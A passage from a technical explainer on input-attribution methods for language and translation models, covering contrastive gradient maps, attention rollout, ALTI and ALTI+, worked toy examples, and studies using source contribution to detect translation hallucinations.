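| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast added about 1.5 percentage points to the students' accuracy, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. For erasure, contrast affected how useful the students found the maps much more than it affected their accuracy. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer would most need an explanation, the students did little better than a coin toss with any of the maps.

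### Less difference for text classifiers

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found almost no benefit from contrast in text classification. They asked some people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, say, a nurse, and others to mark the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. People given the contrastive question marked four words on average instead of eight. But the models' contrastive and ordinary maps matched both sets of markings about equally well. For film reviews with only two labels, the two kinds of map were nearly identical, with a correlation above 0.99.

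This is consistent with the results for language models. The five labels were all medical professions, and a word like "dental" points to "dentist" whatever the alternative is. The next word in a text has to fit the grammar, topic and tone, so the choice against different alternatives can depend on different parts of the input. Contrast probably matters more when a model has many kinds of alternatives.

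### Explaining real mistakes

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tried contrastive maps on mistakes that language models make in standard benchmarks. They computed the maps with a form of relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network. For following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus), they used a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. For GAIA2, where a model works as an agent with software tools, they used one with 4 billion parameters, and the inputs averaged about 12,000 tokens.

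The target was the first token at which an answer went wrong. Four large language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that would have put the answer back on a correct path. Tan and colleagues looked for it among the model's ten most probable tokens, then among those of a stronger model, and chose one by hand if both searches failed. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the foil.

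Only 17% of the failures on GAIA2, about 20% on IFEval and EvalPlus, and 41% on MATH met these conditions. Many mistakes have no single token that would correct them, so the most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable foil, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2.

The map often helped when there was a usable pair. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma in this model, but clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues found that too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

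The maps revealed a likely cause in most of the usable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but did much worse on MATH. When calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, one model wrote "1.4" and then 0 instead of 1. A map can show that the model used the numbers in the question, but not where its arithmetic went wrong. In a closer analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the input map failed to explain 23. Following the scores from layer to layer explained some of these, but not many of the mathematical mistakes.

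Whether a map "explains" a mistake is also a matter of judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases. A deletion test on 60 failures gives firmer evidence that the maps found tokens that mattered. In every case, masking the highest-ranked tokens, 1.7 on average, stopped the model from choosing the wrong token. Masking by the plain gradient's ranking took 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. However, a model that abandons a wrong token may still not choose the right one.

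### Choosing one foil or many

The choice of foil can reverse the ranking of the input tokens. In the small model, the gradient × input scores for "bark" are:

| Foil | "dogs" | "often" |
|---|---|---|
| "barks" | 4 | 0 |
| "blue" | 3 | 6 |
| Plain average of both | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average weighted by probability | 3.99 | 0.04 |

"Dogs" matters most for choosing a plural verb over a singular one, and "often" matters most for choosing a verb over another kind of word. A user who sees only one of these maps could draw the wrong conclusion about what the model relies on, even though neither map is wrong.

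Related foils tend to give similar maps. Yin and Neubig explained GPT-2's choices against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils by their maps. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself", so any of these can probably be used to explain why the model chose a masculine pronoun. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-ranked tokens stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their conclusions are stable. It could also mean that the maps are not very specific to the foil, since every contrast with the same target includes that target's own map.

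A user with no particular foil in mind can contrast the chosen word with the others. Wang and Wang compare three ways to do this for image classifiers. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of the other classes' maps, max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class, and weighted contrast subtracts an average weighted by each class's share of the remaining probability. In the small model, max contrast uses "barks" as the foil, and the last two rows of the table show the other two methods.

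In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, a plain average would consist almost entirely of words to which the model gives almost no probability. Weighted contrast avoids this. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, it gives the same map as explaining the target's probability, apart from scale. It is exactly the gradient of the target's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so its scores don't vanish just because the model is confident. Multiplying 3.99 and 0.04 by 0.018, the total probability of all the other words, gives the log-probability scores of 0.072 and 0.0007.

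Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. A classifier gave "albatross" a probability of 0.22 and "northern fulmar" 0.73. They then blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross", which should have raised its probability. When they used the ordinary Grad-CAM map to choose the pixels, the probability fell below 0.05. When they used weighted contrast, it rose to 0.84.

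Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Changing an image in the direction of the ordinary or mean-contrast gradient mainly raised the target's logit, while max and weighted contrast raised its probability and the classifier's accuracy. In bird photographs with two likely species, they kept only the pixels that favoured the less likely one. That species' share of the pair's combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with weighted contrast. However, they couldn't reproduce the look of the original heat maps; theirs had much larger negative areas.

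Users can also compare groups of words, for example to ask why a model chose a plural verb rather than a singular one. They add up the probabilities in each group and explain the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. The gradient of this logarithm is the weighted average of the plural verbs' logit gradients minus that of the singular verbs, where each verb's weight is its share of its group's probability. This suits questions about grammar or meaning better than comparing one verb from each group.

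Whole answers are harder to contrast than single words, because there are far too many possible texts to list. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) object that contrastive methods need the user to specify candidate outputs in advance, which isn't practical for free-form text. Their own method hides different parts of the input and collects the answers the model gives. They suggest that the log-probabilities of these answers could be used to contrast them, without the user having to specify candidates beforehand.

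## Layer contributions: how much of each token reaches the final hidden state

At each layer, layer-contribution methods estimate how much of the vector at each position came from each position in the layer below. Chaining these estimates across layers gives a mixing map, which assigns each input token a share of the final hidden state.

### Attention rollout

Only attention moves information between positions, so the attention weights are a natural place to start. In the small model, they are 0.25 for "dogs" and 0.75 for "often". But by the tenth layer of a deeper model, the vector at the position of "dogs" also holds information from other tokens, so a weight of 0.25 on that position no longer means a weight of 0.25 on the word "dogs".

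Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own weights. Rollout averages these weights into a matrix W, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each sending position. The residual connection adds the layer's input to whatever attention brings in, so the output is roughly (W + I) times the input, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Halving this makes each row sum to one again:

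A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives the rollout:

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

The multiplication adds up the contributions from every route information can take. Suppose the small model had residual connections and two layers with the same weights. "Dogs" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its row in A is (1, 0). The row for "often" is (0.125, 0.875). Information from "dogs" can reach the last position by two routes. It can stay at its own position in the first layer and move in the second, which gives 1 × 0.125, or move in the first layer and stay at the last position in the second, which gives 0.125 × 0.875. The total is 0.23 for "dogs", which leaves 0.77 for "often".

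Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token with an "unknown" marker, ranked the tokens by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared that ranking with the attention scores. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a small relative of BERT that classifies film reviews, they compared both with gradients instead, and both correlations were low (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

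Their model uses context from both directions. In a model that generates text from left to right, information can flow from "dogs" to "often" but not back, so the share of "dogs" grows with every layer. In the example above, it would reach 0.80 after twelve layers, even though attention in each layer favours "often" three to one. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias towards early tokens and advised correcting for how many positions each token can attend to.

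Depth also makes the rows of the rollout matrix more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this by half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. When this distance is small, every position has nearly the same map. In the example, the distance falls from 0.875 after one layer to 0.20 after twelve. They found that the rows converged with depth in transformers trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar data. They note that convergence alone is no evidence that the model has learned anything, because multiplying matrices of this kind tends to produce it.

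### Counting the vectors as well as the weights

An attention weight is only half of what attention adds to a position. The other half is the vector that it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head at position i as a sum with one term per position:

output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

Here α_ij is the attention weight, and f(x_j) is the vector at position j after the head's learned matrices have transformed it. If f(x_j) is close to zero, position j adds almost nothing, however large its attention weight is. Its contribution is therefore measured by the length (norm) of the whole term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖.

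This changed the interpretation of BERT's very large attention weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The separator carries little meaning, and other researchers had found that changing its weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that its transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel. A head with nothing useful to collect can apparently add very little by putting its weight on the separator. The norms, unlike the weights, also showed that BERT collects less from common words than from rare ones.

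In the small model, the transformed vectors are (1, 2) for "dogs" and (6, 0) for "often". Their lengths are 2.24 and 6, so their shares of the total are 0.27 and 0.73.

### Measuring the residual connection

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* by extending the sum to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it in BERT.

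The residual connection is easy to include, because it just adds the position's own vector. Normalisation looks harder. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned scales γ and adds a learned bias β. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so if the vector y is a sum of parts y_j, then

LN(y) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (y_j − mean(y_j)) / s(y) + β

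where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole vector. The parts add up exactly to the block's output, apart from the biases. The split does take s(y) and the attention weights as given, although both depend on the tokens.

We can use these parts to compare what a position receives from other positions with what it keeps of its own vector. The table shows the share that came from other positions in BERT, averaged over Wikipedia text.

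| What the analysis includes | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97% |
| Weights and vector norms | 85% |
| Weights and a residual fixed at one half (rollout) | 49% |
| Norms and the actual residual | 22% |
| Norms, residual and normalisation | 19% |

Rollout therefore overestimates the mixing in BERT by a factor of about 2.6, and the error compounds across layers. If each layer kept 51% of a token's information at its original position, only 0.03% would have stayed there throughout all twelve layers. If each layer kept 81%, the figure would be 8%.

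### GlobEnc: norms combined with rollout

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed one layer at a time. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) puts Kobayashi and colleagues' norms into rollout's matrices in place of the attention weights, so that a measured residual contribution replaces rollout's fixed half. It also includes the second normalisation, which in BERT follows the feed-forward block, but leaves out the block's own output because its non-linear function doesn't split into one part per token. The block still has a small indirect effect, because its output helps determine the standard deviation used in that normalisation.

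To see what each addition achieved, they compared the maps with gradient × input scores for the correct class. These are the average rank correlations for BERT on three classification tasks:

| Measure used in rollout | Film reviews | Sentence inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norms, fixed residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
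| As above, plus first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| As above, plus second normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Norms and the actual residual account for almost all of the improvement. Surprisingly, the fourth row, which uses the exact decomposition of the attention block, does about as badly as plain rollout until the second normalisation is included. An exact account of each attention block therefore doesn't guarantee a good map of the whole model. The comparison is also limited because it rewards agreement with gradient maps, which have faults of their own.

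### ALTI: closeness instead of length

ALTI keeps the exact decomposition of the attention block but drops the norm as the measure of each part. Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for this change.

One problem with measuring a token's contribution by the length of its transformed vector is that length ignores direction. Length would be a fair measure if the transformed vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, because their lengths would then add up. The vectors at different positions of a transformer layer do tend to point in nearly the same direction, but Ferrando and colleagues found that the transformed vectors spread out much more, especially in the early layers. A long transformed vector can therefore point away from the block's output, with the other vectors cancelling most of it.

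The other reason is that a few entries of these vectors have extremely large values. The ordinary norm squares every entry, so these outliers dominate it. In a vector with one entry of 10 and ten entries of 1, the outlier makes up half of the sum of absolute values but 91% of the sum of squares.

ALTI therefore measures how close each transformed vector comes to the block's output, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. Write y_i for the output at position i, T_ij for the transformed vector from position j, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values. The contribution of j to i is

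c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_ij‖₁) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_ik‖₁)

The zero vector is at distance ‖y_i‖₁ from the output, so the numerator is how much closer T_ij is to the output than the zero vector is. If T_ij is further away than the zero vector, its contribution is zero. The denominator makes the contributions sum to one.

In the small model the output is (7, 2), with a Manhattan length of 9.

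| Token | Transformed vector | Distance to (7, 2) | 9 minus distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | (1, 2) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 3 | 1/3 |
| "often" | (6, 0) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 | 2/3 |

The contributions form a matrix C for each layer, and ALTI multiplies these matrices just as rollout does:

R = C_L · C_(L−1) · … · C_1

The row for the position from which the model makes its prediction is the mixing map.

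Measuring closeness instead of length matters more than choosing Manhattan distance over ordinary distance. In a deletion test on BERT with film reviews, length (the norm) scored 0.13 for comprehensiveness, closeness in ordinary distance scored 0.30, and closeness in Manhattan distance scored 0.32. Adding the second normalisation, which fixed the norm-based scores in GlobEnc, made a negligible difference to ALTI. This suggests that the failure in the fourth row of the GlobEnc table came from measuring by length, not from the first normalisation.

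ALTI was originally a method for BERT-like models, which normalise after each block. Most current language models normalise before it, which changes the formula for the transformed vectors. Ferrando and colleagues derived the new formula in 2023, and Arras and colleagues later adapted it to Llama models, which use a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean.

### The same map for every candidate word

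None of these calculations used an output vector, so the methods are all class-blind and give "bark", "barks" and "blue" the same 1/3 and 2/3. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, attribute this to timing, arguing that all the candidate tokens share the attention weights because the model computes them before it emits a token. But timing can't be the whole reason, because the model also computes the logits beforehand, and those differ from word to word.

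The same holds for image classifiers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates how much each image patch contributes to the vector passed to the classification head, regardless of which class has the highest logit.

### ALTI+: source sentence and translation so far

ALTI+ explains translation models that have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token. The decoder generates the translation word by word, using those vectors and the words it has already generated, called the target prefix. Rollout and ALTI handle a single stack of layers, so they could not combine these two inputs.

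In each decoder layer, self-attention first collects information from the target prefix. Cross-attention then collects information from the encoder's vectors, and its residual connection adds the output of self-attention. The resulting sum receives source information only through the encoder's vectors and prefix information only through the residual. Ferrando and colleagues apply the ALTI formula to this sum, with the residual as one extra term, and then divide the residual's share among the prefix words in proportion to their contributions in self-attention.

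Suppose a model is translating the German "Hunde bellen" as "Dogs bark" and has written "Dogs". In one decoder layer, the contributions at cross-attention might be 0.1 from the encoder's vector for "Hunde", 0.5 from its vector for "bellen" and 0.4 from the residual. If the contributions at self-attention are 0.25 from the start-of-sentence marker and 0.75 from "Dogs", the residual's 0.4 splits into 0.1 for the marker and 0.3 for "Dogs".

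The encoder has already mixed the two German words, so the method must trace its vectors back to the source tokens. Ordinary ALTI does this. If the vector for "Hunde" is 80% "Hunde" and 20% "bellen", and the vector for "bellen" is 30% "Hunde" and 70% "bellen", the source shares become:

"Hunde": 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.23

"bellen": 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.37

From the second decoder layer on, the vectors at the prefix positions also contain information from the source, which they collected in earlier layers. ALTI+ accounts for this with a recursion. Let S_l be the source shares that enter directly through cross-attention in layer l, after tracing through the encoder, and P_l the contributions of the prefix positions in that layer. The accumulated source shares are

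R_1 = S_1

R_l = P_l · R_(l−1) + S_l

The first term of the second line is the source information that arrives through the prefix positions, and the second term is the source information that arrives directly. ALTI+ computes the contributions of the prefix words as the product P_L · … · P_1. If every position took 60% from the source in each layer, the source's share would be 0.6 after one layer and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.84 after two. The prefix's share after two layers would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

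In each row of the final map, the shares of all source and prefix tokens sum to one. Two models could produce the same word with very different splits between source and prefix, and a map of the source sentence alone could not show this difference.

### Why ALTI is not a gradient method

ALTI needs only the model's weights and the vectors, attention weights and standard deviations from an ordinary forward run. The formulas above contain no derivatives, so Liu and colleagues were wrong to call it gradient-based. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text with other media, correctly describes it as a relative of rollout that uses Manhattan distances. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), another survey, also groups it with rollout.

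The two families are connected. Holding the attention weights and standard deviations constant makes the attention block linear apart from its biases. The transformed vector from each position is then the block's derivative with respect to that position's vector, multiplied by the vector itself, much as in gradient × input. A true gradient would also include how the attention weights change with the input. Even with the weights held constant, the derivative is of a hidden vector and doesn't involve any output word.

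### What the methods assume

Multiplying the layers' matrices treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors below it:

x_i(layer l) = Σ_j c_ij x_j(layer l − 1), with Σ_j c_ij = 1

These methods use a single number, c_ij, to represent everything that passes from j to i. In *DecompX* (2023), Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues call this the most important weakness of such methods, because a contribution is a vector and the next layer may use only some of its entries. Suppose a further layer of the small model used only the second entry of (7, 2), the one for grammatical number. It would pass on (0, 2), all of which came from "dogs". Rollout with ALTI's contributions would still give "dogs" 1/3 and "often" 2/3. DecompX avoids this by keeping each token's vector separate through all the layers.

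Leaving out the feed-forward blocks causes a similar problem. These blocks work on each position separately, but they can still change how much each token contributes. For example, if a feed-forward block erased the first entry of (7, 2), again only what came from "dogs" would remain, but the map would not change.

These methods take the attention weights as given, so none of them counts a token's influence on where the model attends. This influence can matter even if little of the token's own vector reaches the final position.

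Finally, the shares are never negative and always sum to one. In the small model, "dogs" adds 2.5 to the logit of "bark" and subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "barks". Its share is 1/3 in both cases, so the share doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers a word's logit.

ALTI's cut-off at zero can remove a decisive token from the map. For example, contributions of (10, 0) and (−3, 2) from the two tokens would also add up to (7, 2). The second vector is at a distance of 10 from the output, further than the zero vector, so its token gets a share of 0 and the other token gets 1. But the second token supplies the entire entry for grammatical number, and therefore the model's entire preference for "bark" over "barks".

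## What a map without the output layer can and cannot explain

A mixing map can't show why the model predicted a particular word, because it doesn't refer to any output word. Ferrando and colleagues describe ALTI's scores as "input attributions for the model predictions", so one might say that such a map explains the overall prediction. This is true only in the sense that the map estimates which tokens went into the state behind the prediction.

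A mixing map depends only on the layers below the output matrix, but which word gets the highest logit also depends on the output matrix itself. Two models can therefore have the same map for the same text and predict different words, so the map alone can't explain why either model predicted its word.

### Changing only the output matrix

Swapping the output vectors of "bark" and "barks" changes the small model's prediction but not *h*. ALTI therefore still gives "dogs" 1/3 and "often" 2/3, while the contrastive gradient × input score of "dogs" for "bark" over "barks" changes from 4 to −4.

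The swap only exchanges two labels. "Dogs" decides between the verbs before and after it, so a map without the output layer could still pick out the right token. Other changes to the output matrix alter which token decides. Suppose that only the output vector of "barks" changes, from (0.5, −1) to (−0.5, 1). The model still predicts "bark", with the same logit of 5.5, but "dogs" is no longer the token that decides between the verbs.

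| | Original vector for "barks" | Changed vector for "barks" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "bark" minus logit of "barks" | 4 | 7 |
| Part of this gap from "dogs" | 4 | 1 |
| Part of this gap from "often" | 0 | 6 |
| Fall in probability of "bark" without "dogs" | 0.48 | 0.004 |
| Fall in probability of "bark" without "often" | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| ALTI share of "dogs" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ALTI share of "often" | 2/3 | 2/3 |

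ALTI ranks "often" first for both the original model and the changed one. That order is right only for the changed model, and readers can't tell from the map which case applies.

### Why ALTI did well in deletion tests

If a mixing map lacks something so important, it is surprising that ALTI beat gradient methods when Ferrando and colleagues tested it in 2022. They used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Three of their datasets contain reviews that are either positive or negative: short sentences about films (SST-2), longer film reviews (IMDB) and reviews of businesses (Yelp). The fourth contains Wikipedia sentences with a missing verb, and the model has to decide whether the verb is singular or plural. These are the comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better:

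| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.083 | 0.284 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |

Averaged over models and datasets, ALTI was 58% better than integrated gradients in comprehensiveness and 38% better in sufficiency. Rollout also ignores the output layer but came last, so ignoring that layer does not explain ALTI's success.

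However, all four tasks had only two classes, so they hardly tested the ability that ALTI lacks. When two probabilities must sum to one, anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so their gradients have the same length and opposite directions. A method can then find the tokens that matter to the one choice between the classes without using the predicted class. In a language model, different tokens can matter for different pairs of words.

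The comparison also left out much of what makes gradient methods class-specific. The table's integrated gradients scores use the length of each token's attribution vector, which discards the sign. For gradient × input, Ferrando and colleagues used either the length or the average of absolute values. A word that counted against the predicted class could therefore rank as high as one that supported it, although deleting the opposing word would raise that class's probability and so lower the comprehensiveness score. The signed dot product might have done better, but they didn't include it.

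The experiment is good evidence that ALTI can find influential tokens in two-class classifiers, but it provides little evidence about why a language model predicted one word rather than another. Deletion tests on language models wouldn't settle that question either, because they track only the predicted word, and some class-blind gradient scores also do well in them.

### Stability across ten models

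Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each pair of models, they compared the two maps' top quarter of tokens and their rankings of all the tokens. ALTI's maps agreed with each other more than the gradient methods' maps did. The test is based on Sundararajan and colleagues' principle of implementation invariance, which is that two models that always give the same outputs should get the same explanations.

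Agreement doesn't make a map correct, since a method that always ranked the first token highest would produce perfect agreement. The ten models also only approximate the principle, because models that make mostly the same predictions may still compute them in different ways.

ALTI can violate implementation invariance, because its map can change even when no prediction does. Suppose that the attention step in the small model made the second entry of every vector ten times larger, and that the second entry of every output vector were ten times smaller. For every possible input, the logits and their gradients with respect to the embeddings would stay the same. But *h* would be (7, 20), with (1, 20) from "dogs" and (6, 0) from "often". ALTI's share for "dogs" would rise from 0.33 to 0.78, which would reverse the ranking.

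### Does training make the hidden state a good guide?

In a real model, training adjusts the output matrix and the lower layers together, so the lower layers learn to produce hidden states that the output matrix can use. A token that contributes a lot to *h* therefore probably affects some of the logits, even if the map was computed without the logits.

This argument is reasonable and may partly explain why ALTI did well in the deletion tests. It is most convincing for a model fine-tuned to make a single two-way decision, because *h* then has little else to encode. In a language model, *h* has to encode everything that matters for the next word, including its grammar, meaning and style. For example, the large share for "often" in the small model reflects the choice of a verb over "blue", not the choice between the two verbs.

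Training also doesn't ensure that the size of a contribution to *h* matches its importance. A small entry in *h* can have a large effect if the output vectors multiply it by large numbers, as in the example with the factor of ten. Normalisation and penalties on large weights limit this rescaling in real models but don't make every entry equally important to every choice.

A token with no effect on *h*, either directly or through the attention weights, could not affect the output, whatever the output matrix. A share of zero in ALTI doesn't show that a token had no effect, because ALTI treats the attention weights as fixed and sets some non-zero contributions to zero.

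### Questions that don't need an output word

One map per prediction is enough for some questions. For example, a developer of a translation system may want to know how much the model relied on the source sentence, and how much on the words it had already written, to predict the next word. The developer can learn this without comparing that word with others the model could have written.

Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ to measure how much the encoder mixes the source words in a six-layer German–English model and in M2M, which translates between 100 languages. In the German–English model, 41% of the final encoder vector at each position came from the token at that position. In M2M it was more than 47%, even though its encoder has twice as many layers.

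They then checked which source word contributed most to each translated word in one decoder layer, and compared the results with human word alignments. ALTI's contributions had an error rate of 38.8%, versus 47.7% for attention weights and 41.4% for the lengths of the weighted vectors. They caution that a map can match human alignments without being faithful to the model, or be faithful without matching them.

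Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested maps by feeding them to a second translation model while it learned to translate. Maps from attention weights helped the model more than maps from integrated gradients or gradient × input. This suggests that class-blind maps can carry useful information about which words correspond. But one of the three most helpful methods used gradients at an inner layer. The maps could also give the second model information about the reference translation, because the researchers had used that translation to compute them.

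### How a translation model skips the source

Attention weights align source and target words poorly, partly because they often fall on the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) found that this tends to happen when the next word depends mostly on what the model has already written. For example, after "ladies and", the model can predict "gentlemen" with little information from the source.

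The vector that each head reads from the end-of-sentence token has almost zero length, so the token works much like the separator in BERT. When a head puts most of its attention weight on this token, it adds very little from the source, and information from the target prefix passes through the residual connection almost unchanged. In one of five training runs, the model used the final full stop this way instead.

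ALTI+ supports this explanation. In almost every decoder layer, the residual connection contributed more when the end-of-sentence token received more attention. The token itself contributed almost nothing to the cross-attention output, even when its attention weight was large.

### When the source contribution falls

Translation models sometimes hallucinate, writing fluent text unrelated to the source. Ferrando and colleagues provoked this by inserting an "unknown" token into the target prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if inserting the token lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from at least 20 to at most 3. As measured by ALTI+, the source contributed much less to these translations.

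The source contribution was also much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Both languages had fewer than a million sentence pairs for training, while French and Spanish had more than 100 million. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a rare language may disturb the model in the same way as the inserted token, but they say this needs more research. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) also found that M2M models relied less on the source for languages with little training data. On average, the models hallucinated in more than 10% of translations for such languages. Another model, SMaLL100, had a higher source contribution at all levels of training data.

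### The same question with the output layer included

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, had already used relevance propagation to measure source and target shares. Their method starts from the logit of the most probable word, so it includes the output matrix, unlike ALTI+. It divides that logit among the parts of each layer, back to the input tokens, keeping only positive contributions at each step and rescaling the total to one.

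The shares can differ from one output word to another. In the small model, "dogs" contributes 2.5 to the logit of "bark" and "often" contributes 3, so the share of "dogs" is 0.45. For "barks", the second entry of *h* lowers the logit and is left out, leaving only the first entry. "Dogs" contributes 1 of that entry's 7, so its share is 0.14. Voita and colleagues calculated the shares only for the word with the highest logit, so they didn't test how much the choice of word matters in a real model.

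In an English–French model, they found that the source share fell as the translation progressed and dropped sharply at the end. Replacing the correct prefix with a random one also lowered the source share, even if the prefix was a single token. Models relied more on the source when they were trained on more data or with minimum risk training, which optimises whole translations generated by the model instead of one word at a time.

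The results for random prefixes agree with those of ALTI+, so leaving out the output layer may not matter much for measuring only the overall split between source and prefix. The two methods seem to give different results for the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues found that it contributed more than any other source token, while ALTI+ assigned it almost no contribution at cross-attention. Both results could be right, because relevance propagation traces the token's influence through the encoder, where it can affect the vectors of other words, and through the attention weights, which ALTI+ treats as fixed.

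### Can a low source share reveal hallucinations?

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, were the first to test ALTI+ on unprovoked hallucinations. They used 3,415 German–English translations that other researchers had flagged as suspicious. Professional annotators had labelled 323 of these as hallucinations. For each translation, they averaged the source share over all the words and treated a low average as a warning sign.

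The table compares this with the model's own log-probability and with LaBSE, a separate model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing gives 50%. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

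| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| Log-probability | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| LaBSE | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |

ALTI+ was very good at detecting translations with no connection to the source. Across all hallucinations, its precision was 12.5%, barely better than the 9.5% from flagging every translation. Dale and colleagues suggest averaging may be the reason, because a few invented words hardly change the average for a long sentence.

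Other evidence makes a low source share look less reliable as a sign of hallucination. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling source words, changing their capitalisation or adding a token. Using relevance propagation, they found that the source share was slightly higher for hallucinations than for normal translations. A better sign was that the same source tokens kept contributing from one translated word to the next. A detector based mainly on this pattern reached an AUC of 91% for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese on hallucinations they hadn't provoked.

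The studies used different attribution methods, languages and ways of provoking hallucinations, so it isn't clear why they disagree. Results from one language pair may also not carry over to others. In *HalOmi*, a benchmark with 18 translation directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) found that conclusions about detectors based on a single pair largely didn't hold.

### From translation models to large language models

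A chatbot that translates may have instructions and sample translations in its prompt, so a low source share can mean that it used those. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama-2 and to Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further on translation, with five sample translations in each prompt. A low source share detected fully detached hallucinations by Tower with an AUC of 97% for German–English and 89% for English–Russian. For Llama-2 on English–Russian, the AUC was 52%, about the same as guessing.

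The difference seems to depend on how the models fail. Tower usually hallucinated by copying a sample translation exactly, which shifts contributions from the source to the sample. In one such case, the source contributed only a quarter as much as the copied sample. Llama-2 didn't usually fail this way.

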